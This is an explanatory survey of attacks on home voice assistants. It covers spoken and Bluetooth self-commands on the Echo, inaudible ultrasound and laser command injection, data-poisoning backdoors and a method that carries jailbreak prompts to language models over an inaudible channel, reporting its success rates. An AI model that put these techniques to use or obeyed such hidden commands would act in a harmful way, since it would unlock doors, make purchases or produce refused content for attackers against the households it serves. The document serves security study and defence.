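# Attacks on home voice assistants through physical presence and poisoned training data

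## What is a home voice assistant, and where can it be attacked?

A voice assistant is software that listens for speech, works out what the speaker wants and acts on it. In a home, it is usually built into a smart speaker or small display, while most of the computing happens on the maker's servers. Amazon's Alexa, Google's Gemini for Home and Apple's Siri are the best-known examples. Early versions mostly played music and set timers, but current ones also shop, book appointments and operate door locks.

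Home voice assistants differ from most other software as targets in two ways. They accept spoken commands, so anyone who can get the right sound to the microphone, or a signal that the microphone converts as if it were that sound, can try to give one. They also learn to understand speech from recordings and text that other people supply, so anyone who can alter that material may be able to change what the assistant later does. *Smart Home Personal Assistants* (Edu, Such and Suarez-Tangil, 2019) reviewed the field before large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) became central to home assistants. It treated every component between the microphone and the controlled device as a possible point of attack, and found that researchers had concentrated on the exchange between user and device and neglected much of the rest.

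### From the spoken words to the lock

Someone in the living room might say the wake word, the phrase that makes the device start recording a request, and then "unlock the front door".

Sound moves a membrane in the microphone, producing a voltage that a converter measures thousands of times a second. Smart speakers have several microphones, partly so that the device can estimate where a voice is coming from and focus on it. Further processing then removes echo and noise. From this point on, the system works only with numbers, and anything that moves the membrane in the same way, whether a person speaking or a television, produces the same numbers.

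A small program on the device continuously compares incoming sound with the pattern of the wake word. When it finds a match, the device starts recording and sends what follows through the home router to the maker's servers. In the design that Edu and colleagues described in 2019, wake word detection was the only step that ran in the home. That has begun to change. The Echo Dot speaker that Amazon (2026) released in October has a chip for on-device AI that improves conversation detection and filters out background noise. But Mohit Agrawal of the market research firm Counterpoint told Herrera (2026), in *Apple’s new home devices are a bet on its upgraded Siri*, that most smart speakers and hubs in homes are low-cost devices that cannot run AI themselves.

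Wake word detectors also make mistakes when no attacker is involved. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) report in *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* that Siri several times began transcribing after somebody nearby said "Are you serious?" or "a series of".

Speech recognition then turns the audio into text. The software finds where speech begins and ends, cuts the speech into short overlapping frames, and computes numbers for each frame that describe how the sound's energy is spread across frequencies. A trained model looks for the words that best fit the sequence. Older systems used hidden Markov models, which describe statistically how one speech sound follows another, and newer ones use neural networks. Both output the best-fitting text, and a noise in which people hear no words can still fit some text fairly well.

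The same recording can go to speaker recognition, which identifies who is talking from the sound of the voice. Each household member first records some speech, which the system uses to build a numerical model of their voice. The system then scores how closely each new request matches the model and accepts the speaker if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold increases false acceptances, where a stranger passes as a household member, but reduces false rejections, where the assistant turns away its owner. Researchers therefore often compare systems by their equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal.

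Many requests don't depend on this check. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* explains that once a home switches to the new assistant, everyone in the home can use it immediately. That is sensible for a device that guests and children share, but it means speaker recognition is often used to fetch the right person's calendar rather than to restrict access.

The assistant then has to turn the text into an action. Alexa used to sort each request into an "intent", a category that developers had defined in advance along with the phrases likely to express it. All Things Distributed's *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025) describes how language models that interpret free conversation replaced these fixed command patterns. In Alexa+, the current version, a routing system picks a model for each request from a pool that includes Amazon's own Nova and Anthropic's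 Claude. The chosen model can make several calls to outside services in a row. In Amazon's example, a single request books a lunch table and then texts the plan to a friend.

An attacker therefore no longer needs to match the exact phrase a developer wrote, and one accepted sentence may now trigger a series of actions instead of just one.

To operate the front door lock, the model issues an instruction to the service that controls it. In the arrangement that Edu and colleagues describe, the assistant's servers pass the instruction to the lock maker's servers, which relay it to the lock. The bolt then moves unless the maker or the household requires a PIN or confirmation. The lock receives a well-formed instruction from a legitimate account and has no access to the sound that prompted it.

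### Transcript or sound

The chain above is a cascaded assistant, in which a speech recognizer transcribes speech and a separate language model processes the transcript. The alternative is an audio language model, which processes sound directly, without a transcript.

A transcript omits nearly everything except the words. This is by design. According to Li and colleagues, speech recognition evens out the differences between people's voices as far as possible, whereas speaker recognition averages out the words and keeps what is individual about the voice. "Unlock the front door" has the same transcript whether the householder said it calmly, a six-year-old shouted it or it came from a television advertisement. The language model in a cascaded assistant therefore has no acoustic evidence that could reveal a fraud, unless another component supplies some. Transcription also helps the defender,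 because everything that reaches the language model has passed through readable text, which software can log and inspect before the assistant acts.

An audio language model converts short stretches of sound into lists of numbers and processes them alongside the numbers that represent written words. Tone, accent, hesitation, a second voice and room noise can all survive this step, though how much of each survives depends on how the developers trained the model. Such a model could in principle detect the flat sound of a cheap loudspeaker in a voice. But an attacker may also be able to influence the answer through a tone of voice or background sound that would be lost in a transcript, and there may be no intermediate text to check.

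Results for one design do not automatically apply to the other. A sound tuned to fool a particular speech recognizer may have no effect on an audio language model. A manipulation that works through the speaker's mood cannot reach the language model of a cascaded assistant, which receives only the words, although it might still disturb the recognizer. Some products may also combine the two designs, for instance by making a transcript alongside the sound, so a product's labeled design is weak evidence of which attacks would work on it.

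### The assistants on sale in late 2026

Amazon's Alexa+ has the longest list of capabilities. On a product page last updated in July 2026, Amazon (2025) lists smart home control, grocery orders, restaurant reservations and food delivery. Alexa+ can also operate websites on its own. In Amazon's example, it finds a repair service for a broken oven, logs in, arranges the visit and reports back, with "no need to supervise or intervene". It stores customers' purchases, delivery addresses and payment preferences, and anything else they ask it to remember. Customers can also forward emails and upload documents for it to summarize or act on, so text written by strangers can enter the same system as the owner's speech. The new Echo Dot connects directly to compatible locks, lights and thermostats.

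Google is moving homes from the older Google Assistant to Gemini for Home. The first speaker it built for Gemini for Home went on sale in June 2026, according to *Meet the new Google Home Speaker, built for Gemini* (Chen and Alexander, 2026). Google states that the basic functions, including smart home control, calendars and reminders, are free, and that a home cannot go back after switching. Google's *100 things to try with the new Gemini for Home voice assistant* lists requests such as locking all the doors and showing the picture from the backyard camera. Google is still changing the product. *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* (Keverenge, 2026) reported in late November that Google had finished rolling out faster responses to common smart home commands and had fixed faults in follow-up requests.

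Apple came last with HomeView, a seven-inch display for the kitchen counter or wall, which went on sale on November 13, 2026. It launched with a beta version of Siri AI, an upgraded Siri that relies on Google's Gemini technology. Herrera notes that Apple's partners are supplying a video doorbell, a thermostat and a smart lock to go with it. Apple says the display recognizes up to six people by their faces before it shows their messages and calendars, and that Siri AI can act across a person's apps if they have a recent iPhone or iPad. HomeView is not on sale in the European Union, where Siri AI is not yet available, according to The Straits Times' *Apple brings AI-powered Siri home with US$299 HomeView hub* (2026).

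The headline figures do not show precisely how many people use these assistants at home. Amazon counts over 600 million Alexa devices, and in October 2026 it said that hundreds of millions of customers used "the new Alexa experiences", but it did not separate home speakers from phones and web browsers. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reports more than 400 million customers in twelve months. That figure is for a shopping assistant that also runs in Amazon's app and on its website and does not require an Echo speaker (Axios, *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping*, 2026), so it does not measure how many households have a listening device.

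### Attacks during use and attacks before use

An attack during use gives the assistant's models a false input without changing them. The attacker, or something the attacker controls, has to reach a device already working in somebody's home, by sound, by light or through a message.

An attacker can change an assistant's models before the assistant is in use. In data poisoning, the attacker does this by altering some of the training data. The usual aim is a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model produce the attacker's chosen output when a particular trigger is present and behave normally otherwise. The trigger might be a short sound, a phrase or a type of voice.

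*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that operate in the physical world, also treats manipulated inputs and planted backdoors as separate threats. It argues that risk grows with each capability a system gains. A device that only perceives can misinterpret its input. If it also has tools and a lasting memory, the same error can lead to an action, or stay in memory and affect later actions. Home assistants have been gaining these capabilities since 2019.

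Attackers differ most in what they can get hold of.

| What the attacker must have | What it makes possible | When |
|---|---|---|
| A voice in the room, or within earshot of the device | Ordinary spoken commands | During use |
| A loudspeaker nearby, possibly the household's own television or phone | Recorded, synthetic or subtly altered speech | During use |
| A line of sight to the device | Commands carried by light, for example through a window | During use |
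| A message that the assistant will read | Instructions hidden in an email, invitation or web page | During use |
| A share of the training data | Altered recordings or transcripts that plant a backdoor | Before use |
| Access to the training process | Changes to the data, the training program or the finished model | Before use |

What an attacker can do depends on knowledge of the model as well as access. A white-box attacker can examine the model's inner workings, while a black-box attacker can only try inputs and observe the outputs. The big makers keep their models private, so a white-box result on a freely available speech model is weaker evidence about a commercial speaker than a test on the speaker itself.

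A backdoor planted through poisoned training data does nothing until the model receives its trigger, which in a home usually has to come through the microphone. An attacker who has poisoned a speech model may therefore still need a loudspeaker near the device, unless the trigger is something that occurs there anyway, such as a common word. But one poisoned model could affect every home that runs it, rather than the single home an attacker can reach by shouting through a letterbox.

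### How researchers measure an attack

Four figures recur in the experiments. One is the poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. If a laboratory trains a speech recognizer on 10,000 recordings and has altered 50 of them to plant a backdoor, the poisoning rate is 50 / 10,000, or 0.5%.

The laboratory then plays the trigger to the finished model 200 times and gets the attacker's chosen text 180 times. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the intended result, here 90%. The intended result varies considerably between papers. A wrong transcript counts as a success in one experiment, while another requires the lock to open, which is much harder to achieve.

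To find out whether the model still works normally, the laboratory measures its word error rate on ordinary speech:

word error rate = (words replaced + words left out + words added) / words actually spoken

If somebody says "unlock the front door" and the model transcribes it as "lock the front door", one word of four is wrong and the word error rate is 25%. The measure counts every word equally, so it doesn't reflect that this error reverses the meaning. A well-made backdoor leaves the word error rate on ordinary speech almost unchanged, which makes it hard to notice.

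Finally, the laboratory adds a detector meant to block attacks and tests it on 1,000 harmless requests, of which it blocks 20. The false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that a defence wrongly treats as attacks, is 2%. At that rate, a household that makes 30 requests a day would have about four refused every week, and people switch off devices that behave like this. A detector that never blocks anything has a false positive rate of zero, so the rate is useful only alongside the share of real attacks that the detector catches.

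Low attack success rates can mislead in a similar way, because an attacker using a loudspeaker in an empty house can repeat the attempt for hours. If each attempt works one time in five, and the attempts are independent, five attempts give a 67% chance of at least one success.

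## What can people and devices in the home do with ordinary speech?

In the simplest attack on a voice assistant, somebody close enough to the microphone says the wake word and asks for something, with no equipment needed. Children and television programmes have set off speakers in real homes this way, and abusive partners have used speakers to monitor and harass their victims. Researchers have also made a speaker give itself commands, but the evidence for this comes from tests, including a trial in three volunteers' homes.

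In *A guide to the security of voice-activated smart speakers*, written for the security company Symantec, Wueest (2017) concluded that the biggest threat to a smart speaker is the other people who can access it. That still holds for any speaker that a household shares.

### Guests, housemates and children

A guest can use any function that the assistant offers to unrecognized voices. Wueest's example was a dinner guest who sets an early alarm for Sunday morning. The same guest may now be able to order groceries, place a call or unlock a door, if the household has connected those services without requiring a PIN or voice check. A guest left alone with the device can also change its settings or pair a phone with it.

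Housemates have more time, and they overhear things. *Analysing and Preventing Self-Issued Voice Commands* (Esposito, 2023), a doctoral thesis on speakers that command themselves, points out that the user has to say a PIN aloud, so anyone within earshot learns it. Personal information is somewhat better protected. By 2017 Google's speaker restricted calendars and to-do lists to the voice that had set them up, but in a quick test it mistook Wueest's brother for Wueest.

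Access to voice history and cameras depends more on the account than on speech. Wueest warned that anybody who could log in to the account could play old recordings and change settings over the internet. Amazon's Drop In feature also let contacts whom the owner had approved start a live call to an Echo. The device beeped and glowed green, then connected without anyone in the room answering. On a model with a screen, the call could include the camera. Amazon left the feature off until the owner enabled it, which helps against a stranger but not against the person who set up the speaker.

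Wueest cited various reports of children who had ordered toys through Alexa without their parents' knowledge. Alexa asked for confirmation before buying, but a child who wants the toy will say yes, and one who has heard the PIN once may remember it. The account holder received a notification and had 30 minutes to cancel. An order did not even require intent, since a parrot in London apparently ordered gift boxes in September 2017.

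### Partners who control the speaker

Domestic abuse differs from these other cases because the abuser often has every permission the system can grant. Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues (2023), in *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail*, interviewed three survivors of partner violence and 17 people who support survivors in the United States. Together they described 39 instances of abuse through connected devices. In one, the abuser used a smart speaker to find out when the survivor would be at the grocery store, then confronted them there. Other abusers talked through speakers in the home, flickered the lights or changed the temperature.

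Speakers rarely came up in the interviews. Spying on the data held by devices such as televisions, routers and speakers came up in only three, compared with 14 for hidden trackers and 13 for hidden cameras. The sample was small and mostly from the Midwest, so it can show what happens but can't establish how common it is.

Better checks on who is speaking would do little to stop an abuser who bought the speaker and linked it to their own account, because the software treats them as a legitimate user. One survivor realized that an abuser's account was connected to her speaker only when his contacts appeared on it. Abuse is also hard to prove. Most participants described a case in which the survivor was sure of the abuse but the device provided no evidence of it, and a partner who shares the device can delete any logs. Removing the abuser's access may also provoke further abuse, particularly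 while the two still live together.

Evidence from 2026 shows that the problem continues, but not how large a part speakers play in it. Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, has a specialist team for abuse through technology. In *Lessons from the Frontline*, Brodie, the team's training lead, lists "the covert use of smart assistants" among the methods perpetrators routinely use. Referrals to the team rose by 78% between the financial years 2024/25 and 2025/26, but that figure covers all kinds of technology, including phones and social media.

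The Mayor of London's announcement *Tech-enabled violence against women and girls is a global emergency* (May 2026) summarizes University College London research that lists home assistants among the devices abusers use. The researchers analysed 1,525 referrals to Refuge from 2019 to 2023. In the most common group of survivors, 54% of cases involved phones, calls or messages and under 4% involved security devices. The published breakdown has no separate figure for speakers, and it can't show whether abuse through them is rare or goes unnoticed.

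### What people believe about the device on the shelf

About half of the participants interviewed by Stephenson and colleagues said that survivors do not think of connected devices as a possible means of abuse because the devices go unnoticed in the home. Some abusers also lie about what they can see. One survivor believed her partner when he said he had no access to their video doorbell, but later found his phone listed in its settings as an authorized device.

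Owners who have no reason to be afraid also misread their speakers. *Alexa versus Alexa* (Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella, 2022) reports a survey of 18 Echo owners. Only 27% knew that a green light meant a call was in progress, although that light may be the only visible sign that somebody is listening in. Two thirds never switched the microphone off, and only one followed any regular security routine, such as muting the device at night. The sample is too small to describe Echo owners in general, and most respondents were under 32. But the answers cast doubt on coloured lights and mute buttons as safeguards, since both depend on owners understanding them and bothering with them.

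### Television, and voices through the door

In April 2017 Burger King broadcast an advertisement in which a voice said the Google wake word and asked what the Whopper burger was. Google speakers in viewers' homes began reading out the Wikipedia article on the Whopper, which people promptly edited. According to Wueest, Google changed its servers within three hours so that the advertisement no longer worked. Burger King then used a different voice, which triggered the speakers again until Google blocked that version too.

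Google appeared to have blocked the particular sound clip, which would explain why a different voice saying much the same thing got through. Because speech was processed centrally, one change on Google's side protected every home at once. But a company can only block a recording it knows about. People notice a broadcast to millions within minutes, while a clip played in one living room probably never gets noticed.

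That September, an episode of the cartoon *South Park* in which characters gave orders to smart speakers triggered Google, Amazon and Apple devices in viewers' homes. Television has also prompted attempted purchases. Wueest cites a January 2017 report of a news anchor whose remark about a child's dollhouse order set off viewers' Alexa devices. Alexa asked for spoken confirmation before buying anything, so a stray sentence from the television was not normally enough, but an attacker can include the "yes" in a recorded clip.

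The broadcast incidents happened in homes, but the people behind them wanted attention rather than access. Wueest judged most accidentally triggered commands more likely to be a nuisance than a serious threat, but a hijacked broadcast could carry more harmful commands. Researchers had already found a way to replace a digital television signal, and intruders had taken over Spotify accounts to play music they chose, though nobody had used either method to command a speaker.

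A neighbour who knows about the smart speaker could shout commands through a closed door while the owners are away. Wueest advised against linking a door lock to a voice assistant for this reason, though the warning was not based on a reported case or a measurement. Doors and windows weaken speech, so success would depend on the building, the distance and how loudly the attacker is willing to shout.

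### How an Echo came to command itself

A smart speaker has microphones and a loudspeaker in the same case, so if the loudspeaker plays the wake word followed by a request, the microphones pick it up. Earlier researchers had used this to make Windows computers and Android phones give themselves commands, but they first had to get malicious software onto the device. Esposito and colleagues did it to Amazon's Echo Dot without installing anything on it.

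The attack went as follows:

1. The attacker finds a way to play sound through the Echo that continues after the wake word. When a skill (a third-party app for Alexa) played a sound clip as part of its reply, the Echo paused the clip at the wake word and cut off the command. Internet radio and Bluetooth audio merely became quieter.
2. The attacker gets connected. For Bluetooth, somebody near the Echo pairs a phone with it, which takes about 25 seconds and no PIN. The phone can reconnect days later. For radio, the victim has to open a malicious skill, perhaps because its name sounds like that of a genuine one, and the attacker can then broadcast to many homes at once.
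3. The attacker streams a synthetic voice that says the wake word and a command. Amazon's servers treat it as a request from the household.
4. If Alexa asks for confirmation, the stream supplies a "yes" a few seconds later.

The drop in volume after the wake word interfered with longer commands. The researchers tried ten synthetic voices with the Echo in three kinds of position, and none got it to dial a phone number. They then found a second flaw, which they called Full Volume. Over Bluetooth, one command left the Echo playing at full volume for the rest of the stream, probably because its software behaved as though the audio had already ended. This flaw doubled recognition of self-issued commands on average.

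A third flaw let the attacker listen as well as speak. Alexa normally closes a skill if the user does not reply within eight seconds. The researchers kept their own skill open for more than an hour at a time by stringing together pauses in a reply, which broke Amazon's ten-second limit on silence. Anything the household then said to Alexa went to that skill, which fetched the real answer from Amazon and read it out in Alexa's voice about five seconds late. The skill could also have given a false answer or asked for a PIN.

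The researchers used their own accounts to test what an attacker could gain:

| Action | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Switch lights on or off | 14 of 15 |
| Call a chosen phone number | 11 of 15 |
| Buy something on Amazon | 5 of 5, once the wrong item |
| Change a linked calendar | 8 of 9 |

The paper's headline success rate of 99% applies to an Echo with objects close around it that reflect the sound back to its microphones. In other positions, the average success rate was above 50%. Ten of the 18 owners surveyed had objects close around their Echo. The researchers mention unlocking a front door as a possible consequence, but the only household devices they tested were lights.

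The researchers also tried the attack on six people in three households. Each household agreed to use the researchers' Echo in place of its own for what the participants thought was a usability test. In all three homes, the researchers paired a device without anyone noticing, then later reconnected from outside, through one or two walls, and issued commands.

The attack's main weakness was that people could hear it. Everyone in the same room heard the synthetic commands, and people in an adjoining room usually did too, but nobody further away could make them out. An attacker would therefore do best at night or in an empty house.

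All six participants noticed slow or wrong replies while the eavesdropping skill was running, and blamed a bug. One restarted the Echo because of its blinking light. The others carried on, and the skill captured all 41 commands the participants gave. People who think they are helping to test a product may forgive its faults more readily than they would in everyday use at home, so these reactions probably make the attack look more effective than it would be there.

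The Bluetooth attack requires half a minute alone with the speaker and, later, a place within wireless range. A partner or recent ex-partner could arrange both much more easily than a burglar could. John Bambenek of the security company Netenrich told Threatpost that people in situations of domestic violence were most at risk.

Esposito and colleagues reported the flaws to Amazon in January 2021, and Amazon rated them as medium severity. The US standards institute NIST later gave the self-command flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Esposito says Amazon's fixes in December 2021 and January 2022 stopped the radio route and the long silences from working in the way the researchers had shown. He calls the repair partial and does not list the Bluetooth route or the Full Volume flaw among the fixes.

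All of these results come from third- and fourth-generation Echo Dots running the Alexa of that time, so the success rates are weak evidence of how well the attacks would work on a current Echo with Alexa+. Only a new test could show whether a current Echo still accepts commands played over Bluetooth.

### Recorded and cloned voices

These experiments used stock voices from Google's text-to-speech service, not the voice of anyone in the house. The assistant accepted the commands because Amazon did not use Alexa's voice training to restrict any actions to recognized voices. An attacker does not need to imitate the owner of a speaker set up this way.

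Imitating a voice is useful to an attacker when the assistant ties a function to that voice, such as reading out a calendar. Payment can also be tied to a voice. Wueest reported in 2017 that, according to Amazon's description of its voice recognition feature, Alexa would stop asking for the purchasing PIN once it recognized the speaker. An attacker with a convincing copy of the right voice would then not have needed the PIN.

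An attacker can play back a recording of a household member, but it contains only what that person happened to say, so the attacker has to catch them giving the exact command needed. Esposito and colleagues considered this impractical and did not test it. Replaying a recording is easier when the voice check covers only one fixed phrase. They describe an earlier attack on Android phones in which the attacker recorded the owner saying the wake phrase and played it back to get past the voice check.

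An attacker who clones a person's voice does not need a recording of them saying the right words. Cloning software builds a model of the voice from a sample of the person's speech and can then produce sentences they never spoke. A voicemail greeting or a video posted online might supply enough speech.

The attacker doesn't need to be in the house either. The cloned sentence can come from a television, a computer playing a web page, an answering machine that plays messages aloud as they arrive, or the smart speaker itself. Anyone with a sample of the voice and a way to play sound in the room can therefore attempt the attack, not only people within earshot.

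None of the incidents and experiments described here involved a cloned voice, so the risk that voice cloning poses to home speakers is still inferred from what the separate parts can do. The size of that risk depends on how well speaker recognition and liveness detection distinguish a cloned voice from a live one. Refusing all artificial speech would shut out some legitimate users because, as Esposito notes, disabled people often use synthetic voices to operate their assistants.

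## How can a command reach the microphone without anyone hearing it?

When researchers made an Echo command itself, everyone in the room heard the synthetic voice. An inaudible command avoids this by using a signal that people nearby do not hear but that the microphone turns into speech. Researchers have produced such signals with light and with sound too high for human ears. Both methods exploit the microphone, so the rest of the assistant receives what appears to be an ordinary request.

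### How a microphone turns ultrasound into speech

People can't hear ultrasound, which is sound above about 20 kHz, or 20,000 vibrations a second. Voice assistants don't need it, so a filter behind the microphone removes it before the converter measures the voltage. A command carried on ultrasound therefore has to become an ordinary speech signal before it reaches the filter, and a small imperfection in microphones and their amplifiers makes this possible.

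In an ideal microphone, the voltage would be exactly proportional to the incoming sound, s. A real microphone is slightly nonlinear, so its output also contains a little of the square of s:

output = k1·s + k2·s² + ...

The constants k1 and k2 depend on the microphone, and k2 is much smaller than k1. The first term only reproduces frequencies that were already in the sound. The squared term multiplies the sound by itself, which creates new frequencies at the sums and differences of the original ones.

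Suppose that an attacker wants a 1 kHz tone to appear in the recording. The attacker plays a steady 25 kHz tone, called the carrier, and makes it swell and fade 1,000 times a second. AM radio carries speech in the same way. If m is the 1 kHz tone and c is the carrier, the sound is

s = (1 + m)·c

This is the same as three steady tones at 24, 25 and 26 kHz, all of them too high to hear. In the microphone, the squared term becomes

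s² = (1 + m)²·c² = ½·(1 + 2m + m²) + components around 50 kHz

The filter removes the three original tones and the components around 50 kHz. The remaining signal includes k2·m, the 1 kHz tone that nobody in the room heard. This tone comes from the differences between neighbouring original tones (26 − 25 = 1 and 25 − 24 = 1).

The remaining difference, 26 − 24, adds an unwanted tone at 2 kHz, a quarter as strong as the intended one. Speech contains many frequencies at once, so it produces many unwanted tones, and the recognizer has to distinguish the words from them.

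Squaring also limits the range. If half as much ultrasound pressure reaches the microphone, the recovered speech is only a quarter as strong.

### Through the air

*DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) tested inaudible commands on 16 kinds of device, including phones, laptops, an Apple Watch, an Amazon Echo and an Audi car. It counted a command as successful only if the assistant transcribed every word correctly. Nearly all the devices accepted inaudible commands, at distances from 2 cm to 175 cm. The Echo responded at up to 165 cm, both to its wake word and to a command to open the back door.

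The range depended mostly on the microphone hardware. Different iPhones running Siri gave very different results, and the iPhone 6 Plus accepted only the wake phrase, from 2 cm away. A manufacturer can evidently build a phone that resists the attack fairly well, though Apple may not have done so deliberately.

The laboratory conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers pointed each device's microphone at the loudspeaker, choosing the most responsive one if there were several. In tests with background noise, an Apple Watch obeyed "turn on airplane mode" every time with office noise playing, but only 30% of the time with simulated street noise. The wake phrase still worked in 90% of attempts with street noise, because it has fewer words for the recognizer to get wrong.

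*Inaudible Voice Commands*, by Song and Mittal (2017) at Princeton, reported similar distances at about the same time. Their commands succeeded 80% of the time against an Echo at 2 m and every time against an Android phone at 3 m.

More power does not easily extend the range, because a loudspeaker distorts sound in much the same way as a microphone. Beyond a certain level, it starts to emit the hidden command audibly, as Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) explain in *Light Commands*. In work known as LipRead, another team split the signal among 61 loudspeakers and reached 7.6 m before audible leakage became a problem again. Several unconnected ultrasound sources in one room can also create audible by-products, according to *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019), and these could give an attack away.

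### Through the table

Ultrasound also travels through solids. In *SurfingAttack*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2020) fixed a small vibrating disc to the underside of a table and sent commands through the table top to a phone lying on it. The vibration spreads outwards in all directions, so the phone's position and orientation hardly mattered. Other objects on the table did not block the commands.

The attack worked on 15 of 17 phones. The two that resisted both had curved backs, and the researchers concluded that the build of the phone's body was the most likely reason. The material of the table mattered more:

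- Metal carried the command furthest. A phone responded every time at the far end of an aluminium strip 9 m long, although the strip was only 15 cm wide and hardly resembled a household table.
- Glass carried it across the whole 85 cm of the test table.
- Fibreboard, common in cheap furniture, carried it no more than 50 cm.
- A plastic table top blocked the attack at the power available.

A tablecloth with a woven polyester surface made almost no difference, but one with a soft backing stopped the attack completely.

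Yan and colleagues also hid the assistant's spoken replies. Their first command turned the phone's volume down, and a microphone hidden under the table picked up the faint answers. They could then converse with the assistant, which read out a security code from a text message and placed a call in which a synthetic voice impersonated the owner. Five volunteers in the laboratory noticed nothing as long as they did not look at the screen. The sample is tiny, but the result is consistent with measurements showing that, in a quiet room, the replies faded into the background noise beyond about half a metre.

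The vibrations did not reach the microphones of two home speakers, an Amazon Echo and a Google Home. The researchers attributed this to the position of the microphones and to energy lost between the table and the speaker's casing, and thought a stronger amplifier might overcome it. A phone on the kitchen table can also control a home, but Sugawara and colleagues found that the Siri and Alexa apps would not carry out commands such as opening the front door until the owner unlocked the phone.

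### From the household's own loudspeakers

Both methods need a special transmitter close to the target. *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (Nuit)* (Xia, Chen and Xu, 2023) describes an attack that doesn't need one, because it uses sound near the upper limit of hearing, which ordinary loudspeakers can play. An attacker can hide the signal in a video or streamed music and let the household play it. In *The NUIT Attack Uses Near-Ultrasound Audio to Silently Command Your Voice Assistant*, Chen gives the example of a smart television playing a YouTube video near a phone or an Alexa device. A video call could also carry the signal.

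The command can come from the target device's own loudspeaker or from another device nearby. *Uncovering the unheard* (2023), the announcement by the University of Texas at San Antonio, names Siri, Google Assistant, Alexa and Cortana as affected. TechSpot's *New ultrasonic attacks can issue malicious commands to voice assistants* reports mixed success in tests on 17 devices, including a first-generation Echo Dot and a Google Home.

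Commands from a device to itself had to fit into 77 milliseconds, far too little time for a sentence at normal speed. Attacks in which one device sends commands to another are therefore more worrying in a living room, where a television and a smart speaker often stand a few metres apart. Such an attack resembles the Burger King advertisement, except that viewers would not hear the command.

The attack works only if the household plays the file loudly enough and the file still contains its highest frequencies, which online services may discard when they compress audio.

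### Long instructions for a language model

All of these attacks delivered short commands. An assistant built on a language model can follow much longer instructions, but sending them by inaudible ultrasound distorts them badly. The air absorbs high frequencies, and echoes from the walls interfere with the direct sound. Moving the device slightly can change what the microphone receives. Ordinary loudspeakers and microphones also perform unevenly at these frequencies because they are designed for audible sound. An instruction several sentences long may therefore fail even when a short command such as "Turn on airplane mode" gets through.

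Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sirens' Whisper*, published in March, tackled the distortion by measuring it and then cancelling it in advance. In outline, the method has three steps:

1. Play single test tones through ordinary loudspeakers, record them with ordinary microphones in different surroundings, and note which frequencies each tone produces in the recording.
2. Average the results into a table of numbers, M, that predicts the recording from the sound played: recording = M × sound.
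3. Work backwards from the speech that should appear in the recording to the sound that would produce it.

Simply inverting M fails, because tiny measurement errors would lead to huge corrections at frequencies that the equipment barely reproduces. The researchers therefore looked for the sound X that makes this total as small as possible:

|M·X − wanted speech|² + λ·|X|²

The first part measures how far the predicted recording is from the wanted speech. The second part penalizes extreme corrections, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. The method is approximate because M comes from single tones and cannot fully capture how the many tones of real speech mix in the squared term. It was still accurate enough in practice, with between 2% and 4% of words coming out wrong in tests with background noise.

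The researchers used this channel to deliver jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to answer requests its developers trained it to refuse. The prompts had to consist of pronounceable words, last less than a minute and work on the first attempt. Existing jailbreaks that use meaningless strings of text mostly failed to meet these conditions because the recognizer could not transcribe them.

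For the main tests, a loudspeaker played the signal one metre from an iPhone 14 Pro. Most of the target models read text, so a cloud service transcribed the recording for them, as in a cascaded assistant. Two were audio language models. Each target model received 50 harmful requests, and another language model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the answers. The non-refusal score is the share of requests that the target model did not refuse. The second score, also from 0 to 1, measures how specific and convincing the answers were, with refusals counting as zero.

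| Target | Input | Non-refusal | Specific and convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Air | Transcript | 0.94 | 0.925 |
| Grok-4 | Transcript | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek | Transcript | 0.78 | 0.745 |
| GLM-4-Voice | Sound | 0.98 | 0.813 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | Sound | 0.58 | 0.503 |

The table gives the best result for each of these models. The researchers also attacked four small open models, with scores ranging from moderate to almost perfect. AutoDAN, an older jailbreak method, did slightly better than theirs on DeepSeek and Grok-4 when they sent it through the same hidden channel. The channel is therefore a more important contribution than their jailbreak method, because it can carry whatever wording works best at the time.

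Distance made little difference. Against Grok-4, the non-refusal rate fell from 0.78 at 1 m to 0.76 at 4 m, and it was 0.70 when the loudspeaker stood at a right angle to the phone. The researchers also played recorded noise from offices, restaurants, parks and streets through a second loudspeaker in the laboratory, and the rate stayed between 0.72 and 0.78. These tests reproduced the noise of such places, but not their echoes, furniture or people walking about.

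To check that the signal was inaudible, the researchers seated 32 people a metre from a loudspeaker. Each listener heard a background recording with the hidden signal and one without it. They then heard a third sample and had to say which of the two it matched. They were right between 47.5% and 52.5% of the time, depending on the background, which is no better than guessing. These listeners were trying to hear a difference, so people busy with something else would be even less likely to notice one.

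But the youngest listener in the study was 21, and the signal extended below 20 kHz. Zhang and colleagues had avoided the range from 18 to 20 kHz because children can still hear it. Young children or a dog might therefore hear a signal that the adults missed.

Ling and colleagues also examined possible defences. One existing method checks the recording for ultrasound that rises and falls with the speech. On two of their three recording devices, the built-in filter had removed the ultrasound, so the method had no ultrasound to compare with the speech. Software that screens the text for harmful requests might stop a jailbreak, but it would be less useful against a hidden command such as "unlock the front door", because the words are normal.

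The experiment did not include a smart speaker, a wake word or any action in a home. A jailbreak would be of limited use to an attacker there, since the assistant would only read the forbidden answer aloud to whoever was home, if anyone. The greater concern is a long hidden instruction to an assistant that can act on it, such as Alexa+. The researchers argue that their channel could carry such an instruction, but they did not test this.

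### How light becomes sound

Sugawara and colleagues found that microphones also respond to light. They varied the brightness of a laser beam to follow the wave of a recorded command and aimed the beam at the small hole where sound enters. The microphone produced the same kind of signal as it would for a voice. The voltage follows the brightness directly, so this method doesn't need the squared term.

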